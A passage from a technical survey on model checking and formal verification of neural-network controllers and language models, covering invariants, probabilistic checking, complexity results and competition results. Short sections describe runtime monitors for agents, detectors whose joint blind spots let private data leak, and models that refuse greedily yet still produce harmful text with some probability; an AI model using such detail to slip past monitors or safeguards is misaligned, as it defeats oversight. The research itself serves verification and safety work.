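whiRL 2.0 also searches for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. In Aurora's case these are limits on a single decision, such as how far the rate can drop under excellent conditions, and not inductive invariants in the sense above. They still revealed something about training. Several copies of Aurora earned similar rewards on the same training data, yet they failed under different conditions. Some kept sending too fast only when the past ratios of data sent to data received varied by a factor of at least two, while in others the size of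 the ratios mattered.

### Invariants for a network with memory

A recurrent network also runs over many steps, and its memory links each step to the next. Jacoby and colleagues use invariants to avoid copying the network. In their example, one neuron outputs v = ReLU(m + x), where m is its previous value and x is the current input. Each input lies between −3 and 3, m starts at 0, and the output must stay below 16 for five steps.

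Unrolling would take five copies of the network, while checking the invariant "at step t, m is at most 3(t − 1)" takes only one. The invariant holds at t = 1, where m = 0. If it holds at step t, then v is at most 3 + 3(t − 1) = 3t, which is the limit for m at step t + 1. The output is therefore at most 15 up to step 5.

The program, RnnVerify, uses a MILP solver to generate candidate limits of this linear form and Marabou to check them. The tests used six networks of about 220 neurons that recognise speakers by voice, over 2 to 20 steps. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness queries, or 67%, with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and reached no verdict on the rest. On a smaller network, it settled a query over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

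Each query compares the right speaker only with the runner-up, so a proof does not rule out a third speaker getting the highest score. The linear bounds keep growing with t, although the network's values usually do not, and RnnVerify proved fewer queries over longer sequences.

### When the environment can respond in several ways

Aurora's properties concern single runs. Akintunde and colleagues use CTL, which can describe branching futures, because the environment in their model can respond to each action in up to b ways. The network has ReLUs, and the environment's responses are piecewise linear, meaning they are made of straight pieces, as a ReLU is.

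#### Why no algorithm can decide reachability

The proof that reachability is undecidable uses the system to simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The symbols are 0, 1 and 2, and the system's state stores the tape to the left and right of the reading head as two decimal numbers. If the symbols to the right are 2, 1, 2, the number is 0.212. To move right, the system multiplies this by ten to get 2.12, where 2 is the next symbol and 0.12 is the rest of the tape on the right. To add a symbol σ to the left part, stored as ω, it computes (σ + ω)/10.

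Extracting the whole part of a number is difficult because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, while the whole part jumps at each whole number. But the digits never exceed 2, so the fraction is never above 0.222…, and the network's output can rise continuously in the unused gap between there and the next whole number. No algorithm can decide reachability for all such systems, because it would also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

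The construction works even with a single starting state and no uncertainty in the environment, but it needs numbers with unlimited digits. If the state had a fixed number of bits, there would be finitely many states and the question would be decidable, at least in principle. The theorem does not rule out k-induction succeeding on particular systems.

#### A logic with a limited horizon

Akintunde and colleagues therefore restrict CTL to formulas such as AXᵏφ ("on all paths, φ holds after k steps") and EXᵏφ ("on at least one path, φ holds after k steps"). Checking these formulas is PSPACE-hard and in coNExpTime. The common case, "every path stays safe for k steps", is only coNP-complete, as is proving an input–output property of a single network. Checking takes more computation when a formula mixes the two path quantifiers, because the encoding may need a separate copy of everything that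 follows for each response, up to bᵏ copies.

A single path is enough to show that a safety property is violated. The algorithm can either build one MILP, in which 0/1 variables select the environment's response at each step, or build a separate MILP for every path and solve them in parallel. The team's program, VENMAS, passes either kind to Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver. The method takes the transition system, the temporal formula and the way of splitting up the paths from model checking, and uses MILP to solve the resulting problems.

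#### An aircraft and a frozen lake

VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice, and each has five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. In the model, a pilot who is not yet following the advice responds with one of three accelerations. The other aircraft flies level, starting 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending towards it. The property to check is that the two aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds.

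With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, VENMAS found a violation at k = 3. The advice is always to climb, and the pilot always picks the weakest acceleration, 8.05 feet per second squared. The paper's equations of motion give:

| Second | Other aircraft's relative altitude | Own climb rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −129 ft | −22.5 ft/s |
| 1 | −110.525 ft | −14.45 ft/s |
| 2 | −100.1 ft | −6.4 ft/s |
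| 3 | −97.725 ft | 1.65 ft/s |

As with the vehicle and the ditch, every decision is in the right direction. The aircraft are still 22 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so the violation is not a near-collision. At an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the property held for all ten seconds checked. At higher rates, the aircraft entered the 100-foot zone for some seconds, and they later left it in the runs that VENMAS could follow that far.

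The second test is a game on an icy grid of nine tiles, two of which are holes. The network picks a direction, but the player may slip to the left or right of it. VENMAS proved that the player avoids the holes for up to ten steps. It also showed that the player is not guaranteed to be on the goal after any particular number of steps up to ten.

The times below are for both proofs and violations, and each check had a limit of one hour. In the last column, VENMAS handled the paths one after another.

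| Test | Steps | One MILP | One MILP per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, no holes | 8 | 3,476 s | 10 s |
| Frozen lake, no holes | 10 | time-out | 111 s |
| VerticalCAS, descent 19.5 ft/s | 10 | 0.5 s | 170 s |
| VerticalCAS, descent 40 ft/s | 10 | 1,761 s | 3,184 s |
| VerticalCAS, descent 43.5 ft/s | 10 | time-out | time-out |

The difference comes from the bounds on the variables. On the lake, a single MILP has to cover three possible tiles at once, and its bounds also admit mixtures of tiles that do not exist. When each path is checked separately, the exact tile is known, and simple range calculations ruled out every path before Gurobi solved anything. An explicit-state model checker would do better, because it could run the network once on each of the nine tiles and search the resulting graph to determine safety for any number of steps.

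Better bounds also explain much of the speedup between the two versions of the work. In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues took 797 seconds to check six steps of VerticalCAS at a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, even with eight parallel processes, and the single MILP ran for more than two hours from the fourth step on. In the later version, the single MILP checked the same six steps in 0.18 seconds.

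The model records which responses are possible but not how likely they are. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also unfolds a system for k steps with MILP, but computes bounds on probabilities.

### Grouping states by predicates

Predicate abstraction groups the infinite set of states into a few abstract states. The user chooses true-or-false statements about the state, called predicates, and all states that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state. For the vehicle with the weakened correction, the predicates "x is below −1" and "x is above 2" give three abstract states: far left, middle and ditch.

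A solver query decides whether there is a step between two abstract states. For the step from middle to ditch, the query is

−1 ≤ x ≤ 2, u = N(x), x′ = x + u, x′ > 2

It has no solution, and neither does the query for a step from middle to far left. The vehicle starts in the middle, so it stays there forever. The model checker has to search only a tiny graph, and each query contains only one copy of the network, however long the run is. The abstract state "middle" is the inductive invariant found by hand above.

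The result depends on both the network and the choice of predicates. If the model left out the network and allowed any correction, it would include a step from middle to ditch. With the single predicate "x is above 2", the position −2 would be grouped with the safe starting positions, and the step from −2 to 3 would produce a false alarm. With m predicates, the model has up to 2ᵐ abstract states, although a program needs to build only those it can reach.

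Vinzent, Hoffmann and colleagues developed this method for networks that choose actions in planning problems. For these networks, the query must also state that the network gives the action in question the highest score. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes their 2022 experiments on standard planning problems, to which they added unsafe states and actions with uncertain outcomes. The method did better than predicate abstraction that ignores the policy, and it was usable on more problems than listing all states or bounded model checking. According to the review, the method's main weaknesses are that it requires a formal model of the whole problem, most of its optimisations work only for ReLU networks, and a person has to supply the predicates.

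The last weakness is the most serious, because good predicates make up most of the proof. A follow-up by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction: CEGAR*, addresses it by using false alarms to find new predicates.

### Following sets of states through continuous time

For systems that move continuously, such as aircraft and robots, the main alternative to these methods is to compute reachable sets. The program begins with the set of all starting states and calculates a set that contains every state the system can be in a moment later, then repeats this. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. NNV, which Tran and colleagues published in 2020, does this for neural networks and the physical systems they control. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey, cites NNV.

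It is hard to keep the calculated sets close to the true ones. Suppose the vehicle with the weakened correction is somewhere between 0 and 2. The correction then lies between −3 and 0, and adding the two ranges puts the next position between −3 and 2. The true range is −1 to 0, because the correction is large only when x is large. One step later, the calculated range extends far into the ditch, which the vehicle never reaches. Tools therefore use shapes that record how the values depend on one another, but some excess usually remains, so most of these methods are sound but not complete.

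However, they can work with differential equations and cover the time between two decisions. The formulas for the cart and for VerticalCAS describe only the moments when the network acts, so a pole that tilted too far and recovered within 20 milliseconds would not count as a violation.

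## Can model checking give the probability that a network-driven system fails?

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a violation is, whereas the worst-case checks in the last section only show whether one is possible. On an icy road, any vehicle can slide into the ditch, so worst-case checks would find a violation for both good and bad controllers.

### From a decision process to a Markov chain

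A Markov chain is a transition system with a probability on every step. The probabilities of the steps out of a state add up to 1, and they depend only on that state, not on how the system got there. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a controller also picks an action in each state, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A trained policy determines the action in every state, so fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

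Suppose a vehicle on an icy road can be in its lane, on the shoulder, in the ditch or parked. Once it is in the ditch or parked, it stays there.

| State | Action | To lane | To shoulder | To ditch | To parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lane | drive on | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| shoulder | steer sharply | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| shoulder | steer gently | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

If the network steers sharply, let p be the probability of ever reaching the ditch from the lane, and q the same probability from the shoulder. Then

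p = 0.2p + 0.2q
q = 0.8p + 0.2

The first equation gives p = q/4. Substituting this into the second gives q = 0.25, so p = 0.0625. A network that steers gently has p = 0.1. Every policy on this road fails with probability between 6.25% and 10%, and a model checker can compute both limits from the MDP without any network.

Such questions can be written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which replaces the "on all paths" and "on some path" of CTL with a probability. The formula P<0.08 [F ditch] means that the probability of ever reaching the ditch is below 8%, which is true of the sharp policy and false of the gentle one. The query P=? [F ditch] returns the probability. The query P=? [F≤2 ditch] limits the path to two steps and returns 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04. The overview *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) lists PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset as the mature general-purpose tools.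 For a finite chain, they can solve equations like those above numerically, without a SAT or SMT solver.

### Running the policy only where it goes

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects Storm to trained policies. The program runs the network in the starting state, adds the states the chosen action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. It uses the network only to look up actions, so it works with any architecture.

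| Environment | States in the MDP | States under the policy | Building | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 16 tiles | 17 | 14 | 0.25 s | about 0 s |
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 4.8 s | about 0 s |
| James Bond (Atari game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 1,997 s | 0.3 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 by 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision avoidance, 11 by 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
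| Collision avoidance, 12 by 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s | failed |

The taxi policy visits only 3% of the states and never runs out of fuel. On the collision grid, the policy rules out almost no states, because it can reach every arrangement of the agent and two obstacles, a total of (10 · 10)³ = 1,000,000. But it reduces the number of possible steps between states from 119 million to 29 million. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could handle the chain.

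The frozen lake policy ends in the water with probability 0.18. Solving the equations for this lake gives 3/17, and no policy can achieve a lower probability, so the failures come from the ice and not from the network.

Policies that choose actions at random also give a Markov chain, because their probabilities combine with the environment's. A network that steers sharply half the time and gently half the time has a 7.7% chance of ending in the ditch. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) checks such policies exactly.

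"Exact" here means exact for the given MDP. A second paper titled *COOL-MC* (2026) reports a 3.55% probability of bridge failure under a trained maintenance policy and contrasts this with estimates from simulated runs. The figure's accuracy depends on the model's wear and repair probabilities. The results in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) likewise depend on its MDP, which was built from about 17,000 patient records. That analysis found that the policy relied mainly on earlier doses instead of the patient's changing condition, a weakness that standard evaluation misses.

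### Boxes instead of single states

Continuous states, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, cannot be listed individually. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group them into boxes, each with a range for every variable. The network may select different actions at different points in a box, so their program, MOSAIC, computes bounds on the network's output and keeps halving the box until each piece has a single action or is very small.

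The real state could be in any of these pieces. MOSAIC represents them as alternatives in an MDP and computes the highest failure probability over all of them, which is an upper bound for every state in the box. The choice in this MDP represents uncertainty about the state, since the controller's action is fixed. If the failure probability is 0 in one half of a starting box and 0.2 in the other, the bound for the whole box is 0.2, and splitting the box shows that one half is safe.

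Bacci and Parker tested a pendulum and a pole on a cart. Each action had a 0.2 probability of being executed twice because of a fault. The networks had three layers of 64 units. Over seven steps, the pendulum model grew to about 225,000 states after refinement and took roughly 50 minutes, while the cart model had up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. Seven steps of the cart last 0.14 seconds at the usual 20 milliseconds per step. Refinement reduced the upper bound on the failure probability to zero for a large region of the pendulum's starting states. A high upper bound elsewhere does not prove that failure is likely, since MOSAIC computes no lower bounds.

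If a policy chooses actions at random, the probability of an action can vary within a box. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* handles this with interval MDPs, which give each step a range of probabilities. The 2024 paper on stochastic policies argues that such methods do not scale well to networks with many layers and neurons.

### Simulate, then bound the error

Simulation needs neither a list of states nor bounds on the network. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, let the network choose the actions in an MDP, run the result many times with the Modest Toolset, and estimate the probability from the runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ if the number of independent runs is at least

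n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 18,445 runs, regardless of the size of the network or the number of states. On the icy road, about 1,153 of these runs would end in the ditch under the sharp policy. This would put the probability between 5.25% and 7.25%, with 95% confidence.

In up to one such experiment in twenty, the true value lies outside the stated range, whereas a proof leaves no such chance of error. Ruling out rare failures also takes many runs. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails takes about three million runs without a failure, by the same calculation that gave the number of random words for L*. Each run must also end on its own or be stopped after a fixed number of steps.

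Gros and colleagues applied the method to Racetrack, a game in which a car must reach a goal on a grid without hitting a wall. They used it to examine how close a network comes to the optimal policy, which ordinary model checking can compute from the MDP, and whether further training helps. Checking that a network agrees with a good policy is a poor substitute for running it. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of a network that matches an expert on every tile of the frozen lake except one, where its action leads into a hole.

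*Model checking deep neural networks* lists twelve approaches, of which only Racetrack has an MDP as its model. It classifies the Racetrack algorithm as explicit-state, although simulation never stores the set of states. In the journal version of the Racetrack study, *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022), Gros and colleagues still consider verifiable guarantees for whole systems "far out of reach".

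### Replacing a camera network with its error rates

If a network reads camera images, simulation requires realistic images, and an exact analysis would need a formula for the images each situation can produce. Păsăreanu, Calinescu and colleagues replace the network in the model with its measured error rates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. They used 11,108 test images to measure how often the network reports each value for each true value. These frequencies become probabilities in a Markov chain, in which the controller acts on the reported state while the aircraft moves from its true state.

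Suppose the icy-road vehicle has a camera that reports "lane" 10% of the time when the vehicle is on the shoulder. When this happens, the controller drives straight on, and the vehicle goes into the ditch half the time and stays on the shoulder otherwise. The probability of ending in the ditch rises from 6.25% to 7.5%. With an error rate of 50%, it would be 13.5%.

The result therefore assumes that future images resemble the test images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows that this assumption can fail badly when the lighting changes. In results covering four of the possible states, TaxiNet recognised state (0, 0) in 964 of 1,056 bright images but only 499 of 1,147 dark ones, and state (1, 0) in 475 of 562 bright images but only 125 of 1,094 dark ones.

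A second assumption is that errors at successive steps are independent once the true state is known. Consecutive images look alike, so a mistake is likely to repeat. If each misreading of the shoulder by the icy-road camera lasts until the vehicle leaves the shoulder, the chance of ending in the ditch rises from 7.5% to 8.5% at the same 10% error rate. Zeros in the table are also risky, because the chain treats errors that were never observed as impossible. TaxiNet never output (0, 2) for the state (0, 1) in 477 dark images, but an error rate of up to 0.6% would be compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

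The 2025 paper analyses the scenarios separately and then looks for a limit ε on the probability of failure in the next scenario. A solver such as Z3 checks that, if the limit holds for every possible next scenario, it still holds after the aircraft survives one. This makes the limit an inductive invariant over probabilities instead of positions. With ε = 0.01, the probability of a failure during ten scenarios is at most 9.6%, whatever their order.

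### Text generation as a Markov chain

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for every possible next token, so it can be treated as a Markov chain whose state is the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible texts of five tokens, so model checking has to use a reduced version of the chain.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, present LLMChecker. At each step it follows only the most likely tokens, adding them until their probabilities total at least α or it has k tokens, and it sends the rest to a single dead end. The researchers checked for gendered words, copied phrases, sentiment and readability in texts of 2 to 10 tokens. The chains had between 11 and about 260,000 states. Building and checking the largest, which covered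 Mistral-7B's continuations of "The player won because", took over 13 hours. The probability was 0.0365 for text leaning towards men and 0.0030 for text leaning towards women.

These numbers are exact for the reduced chain but are lower bounds for the language model. In this test α was 0.8, so after five tokens the chain may retain as little as 0.8⁵ = 33% of the probability, and even less where the limit of 15 tokens takes effect first. The readability test used α = 0.6 over ten tokens, so the share guaranteed to be retained is at most 0.6%. It gave 0.0158 for Gemma-2B and 0 for Llama-2-7b. The paper concludes that Gemma's text is slightly more readable, but the removal of tokens from the chain could alone explain the difference.

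Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, turn the lost probability into part of the answer. For a property of finished texts,

kept ≤ true probability ≤ kept + cut off

where "kept" is the probability of the finished texts in the chain that satisfy the property. They checked a small model that plans manufacturing steps, with 53 tokens and a limit of 20 tokens per plan, by building 37,554 chains for different parts and training runs. The version trained on 15% of the data gets every test plan right, yet finished plans account for only 90.7% of its probability on average. For the version trained on 70%, the figure is 97.4%, so its true probability of producing a well-formed plan lies between 97.4% and 100%.

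They also required shaping to come before refinement and finishing, and counted the parts for which the chain proves that this order holds with a probability of at least 90%. The share rose from 25% to 97% as the training data grew from 10% to 30%. None of the retained plans had the wrong order at either level of training data, so the rise came mainly from the cut removing less probability rather than from better ordering.

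For a larger model that writes chemical formulas, the chains averaged 13,150 states and took about nine minutes each. Among the 90 prompts that produced any valid molecule, finished formulas made up 24.8% of the probability and valid molecules 8.4%. The paper attributes the remaining gap mostly to the length limit, but that limit removed only 1.8% of the probability on average over all prompts. Most of the loss must therefore come from unlikely tokens and malformed formulas.

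*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes similar intervals for language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Its program always extends the most likely unfinished text. It raises the lower bound when a finished text satisfies the property and lowers the upper bound when one violates it. Each prompt took about two minutes with answers of up to 32 tokens. The program tested Llama-3.3-70B on 300 prompts likely to provoke toxic text. It proved that the model gives a non-toxic answer less than 90% of the time for 279 prompts and at least 90% of the time for one, and it left 20 undecided. In tests for insecure code, it left 120 to 161 prompts undecided, depending on the model.

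BEAVER settled far more prompts than a sampling method that counts only the probabilities of the distinct answers it has seen. An ordinary statistical test would be a stronger baseline. For Llama, the upper bound on the share of non-toxic answers averaged 24%. If the true share for a prompt is that low, 17 sampled answers are enough to place it below 90% with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. That takes at most 544 runs of the network, close to BEAVER's average of 511, though BEAVER's result is certain rather than statistical.

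*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful requests that a model refuses when it always picks the most likely token. The method follows at most two tokens per step for eight steps, which gives at most 256 texts, and another language model judges them. Four models refused all 100 requests when run this way, but the probability of harmful text was 0.211 for Mistral-7B and between 0.002 and 0.004 for the others. If two tokens always covered 99% of the probability at each step, these texts would cover at least 0.99⁸ = 92% of the total. Where two tokens cover less, that bound is not guaranteed, and differences between models may partly reflect how much probability the method discards.

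The judge labels only the final texts, and a tree of texts has no loops, so the calculation just adds up the probabilities of the final texts labelled harmful. A temporal formula would matter if the requirement concerned the order of events within a text.

### Language models that act

The procedure for trained policies also works when a language model picks the actions. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb put each state, such as a position on the frozen lake, into a prompt and read the action from the reply. A fixed random seed makes the reply repeatable, and Storm checks the resulting chain. The language models generally did worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each result applies only to the prompt wording and seed used, and to an agent that remembers nothing from earlier steps.

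*ProbGuard* (2025) instead uses predicates to group the situations of household agents and self-driving vehicles into a few states, then learns a Markov chain over those states from recorded runs. While the agent runs, a monitor uses the chain to predict the risk of unsafe behaviour. The prediction takes under 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 for driving. A statistical bound limits the error from having finitely many recordings, but it does not show that the predicates capture everything in the agent's past that affects its next step.

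The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that none of its included studies checked the plans of language-model agents against PCTL formulas with a tool like PRISM. Only one, ProbGuard, addressed safety in terms of probability.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that an agent breaks a security policy when the detectors enforcing it can fail, without assuming that the failures are independent. If private data leaks only when two detectors both miss it, and each misses 1% of cases, independence would give a leak probability of 0.01%. But two detectors with the same blind spot could miss the same cases, so a sound bound has to allow for a leak probability of 1%.

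## How do scope and cost compare with SAT, SMT and LP methods?

The methods described so far address very different questions, from whether noise can change a diagnosis to how likely an agent is to leak data. The computation they need can be compared only where they address the same question. For a single question, a model checker and a solver have the same worst case, because the difficulty comes from the question itself.

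### How a formula becomes a network

Finding a counterexample to an input–output property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a fast general method for finding one would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete, though papers on verification often call both problems NP-complete.

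Katz and colleagues stated the result in 2017, and argued that the problem is in NP because one can guess an input and run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. The guess must be short enough to write down in polynomial time, but the input consists of real numbers, and Katz and colleagues gave no limit on their digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which case each ReLU is in. This leaves a linear program, and a standard theorem guarantees that if it has a solution, it has one with few enough digits. Their proof also shows that the exponential cost comes from the number of ReLUs, since the problem takes only polynomial time if that number stays below a fixed limit.

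The proof of hardness turns a logical formula into a network. Take this formula, which is true when exactly one of a and b is true:

(a or b) and (not a or not b)

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not a" is 1 − a, and one ReLU is enough for each bracket:

c₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), c₂ = 1 − ReLU(a + b − 1)

Each value is 1 if its bracket is true and 0 if it is false, so the formula is true when c₁ + c₂ is at least 2.

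The difficulty is that a and b can also take values between 0 and 1. If the formula also contains (a or not b) and (not a or b), no truth values satisfy it, yet a = b = ½ makes all four brackets come out as 1. The network therefore needs two more ReLUs for each variable:

r(a) = ReLU(0.1 − a) + ReLU(a − 0.9)

For inputs from 0 to 1, r(a) reaches 0.1 only at a = 0 and a = 1, so requiring r(a) to be at least 0.1 rules out all inputs in between. The original proof by Katz and colleagues also had a gap in how it handled such values, which a later version repaired.

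A SAT formula with c clauses and v variables can be encoded as a network with only c + 2v ReLUs, so a fast verifier for all networks could also solve SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange show that verification stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (a negative number, zero and a positive number).

### Why exact bits can make it harder

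Finding a counterexample for a quantised network with 8-bit values is again in NP, because one can guess the bits of the input and run the network to check the guess. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) prove in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that the problem becomes PSPACE-hard, and so almost certainly harder than anything in NP, if the property may use bitwise logic and the number of bits is given compactly as part of the problem.

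The pedestrian crossing helps show why. Two bits can encode its state, with 00 for idle, 01 for waiting and 10 for walking. The run idle, waiting, walking, idle then becomes the binary number 00011000. A width of 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits to specify, but a value that wide holds a run of half a million states. A network can divide this value by 4 and round down, which shifts it by one state so that each state lines up with its neighbour. A short bitwise formula can then check every step of the run at once.

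A short question about a quantised network can therefore encode a full model-checking problem, which asks whether a system of n true/false variables can reach a bad state, even if the shortest path there has nearly 2ⁿ steps. That problem is PSPACE-complete. The result matters little for networks in use, whose values have perhaps 4 to 32 bits. Modelling their arithmetic exactly, bit by bit, makes those networks harder to check mainly because each multiplication expands into many constraints.

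| Question | Numbers | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does an input–output property of a ReLU network have a counterexample? | real | NP-complete |
| The same, with a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs | real | polynomial time |
| The same for a quantised network of fixed bit width | bit-exact | NP-complete |
| The same with bitwise properties and a compactly written bit width | bit-exact | PSPACE-hard |
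| Is a ReTL formula with up to two blocks of quantifiers true? | real | in EXPSPACE |
| Can a system of n true/false variables reach a bad state? | bits | PSPACE-complete |
| Can a closed loop reach a bad state within k steps? | real | NP-complete |
| Can a closed loop ever reach a bad state? | real | undecidable |
| How likely is a finite Markov chain to reach a bad state? | exact fractions | polynomial in the number of states |

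The last row looks cheap only because the number of states is the measure. A chain described by n variables can have exponentially many.

### How the fastest verifiers compute a bound

Good verifiers rarely reach the worst case of checking all 2ⁿ combinations of ReLU cases, because a quick bound often settles most of them at once. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds by replacing each ReLU with linear bounds and passing these through the network.

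For the toy network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), with x between −2 and 3, suppose the program needs an upper bound. ReLU(x) raises f, so it needs a line above it: 0.6x + 1.2, which meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. ReLU(2x) lowers f, so it needs a line below it, and 2αx works for any α from 0 to 1. Together these give

f(x) ≤ (0.6 − 2α)x + 1.2

With α = 0 the bound is 3, and with α = 1 it is 4. With α = 0.3 the x terms cancel and the bound is 1.2. The LP relaxation gave the same bound, but this method doesn't need an LP solver. For a large network, the program adjusts thousands of such slopes step by step, much as training adjusts weights.

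The β in the name is a multiplier used within branches. In the branch where ReLU(2x) is active, the bound becomes 1.2 − 1.4x. This equals 4 at x = −2, but the branch contains no negative x. Since x is at least 0 in this branch, the program can add βx for any β ≥ 0 and the bound remains valid. Setting β = 1.4 cancels the x term and lowers the bound from 4 to 1.2. These calculations are matrix arithmetic, so a graphics processor can work on many branches at once.

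### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

In 2026 the main track of the competition had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Each instance pairs a network with a property to check within a time limit. The time limits for one benchmark usually add up to at most six hours. Most of the 13 tools ran on a server with a 24 GB graphics card. The table gives five of the results that Ladner and colleagues report.

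| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Share settled | Wrong, or no valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

Vibecheck, which came second, also combines bounds with branching on a graphics processor. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without branching. It found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Evidently, violations are easier to find than proofs and branching matters most for proofs, though SuperSimple also ran without a graphics card.

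α,β-CROWN had won the year before too, with 2,575 instances settled across 16 benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, already saw the best tools converging on bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

The overall share of 94% hides large differences. Almost a third of the 2026 instances concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters.

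| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 min | 62 of 62 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
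| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | at least 1 of 18 |

The VGG16 figure is inferred from the scores. Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points, and α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400, so it must have scored on every benchmark, including VGG16. Some VGG16 instances allow only one pixel to change, so a single success there may not mean much. The image generators are also easier to verify than their size suggests, because only five numbers can vary.

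### Solvers are moving into temporal properties

Some competition benchmarks resemble model checking problems. In cersyve, a controller comes with a certificate, which is a second network that marks some states as safe. The benchmark combines the controller, the certificate and a model of the environment into one network. A verifier must prove that every marked state meets the safety constraint and that every step from a marked state leads to another marked state. Together these conditions make the marked states an inductive invariant, so checking a single step is enough to cover runs of any length from a marked state.

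α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and NeuralSAT each settled all 12 instances, proving 6 and refuting 6. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and the states consist of two to six numbers. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a flying drone, again through a function that a network has learned. In both cases somebody first has to train a suitable certificate, which replaces the model checker's search for an invariant.

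VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, extends the competition's specification language so that one property can refer to several networks or to several runs of one network. The competition's smaller, extended track included 50 monotonicity questions about the collision-avoidance networks.

### The largest networks for each approach

| Approach | Property class | Arithmetic | Largest network | Kind of guarantee |
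|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation (α,β-CROWN) | input–output | real | 138 million parameters | proof or counterexample |
| Contracts between layers (CoVeNN) | input–output | real | about a million neurons | proof only |
| nuXmv on medical data (FANNet+) | input–output | exact, noise in whole percentages | 622 parameters | proof or counterexample for that noise |
| nuXmv on sampled lines (FANNet+) | input–output | exact | 13,305 parameters | counterexample only |
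| Software model checking (ESBMC) | input–output | bit-exact, fixed-point | 13,305 parameters | proof or counterexample |
| Software model checking (CBMC) | input–output | bit-exact, floating-point | two hidden layers of 64–256 units | proof or counterexample, with false alarms |
| Decision diagrams (BDD4BNN) | counting | bit-exact, binarised | 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons | exact count near one image |
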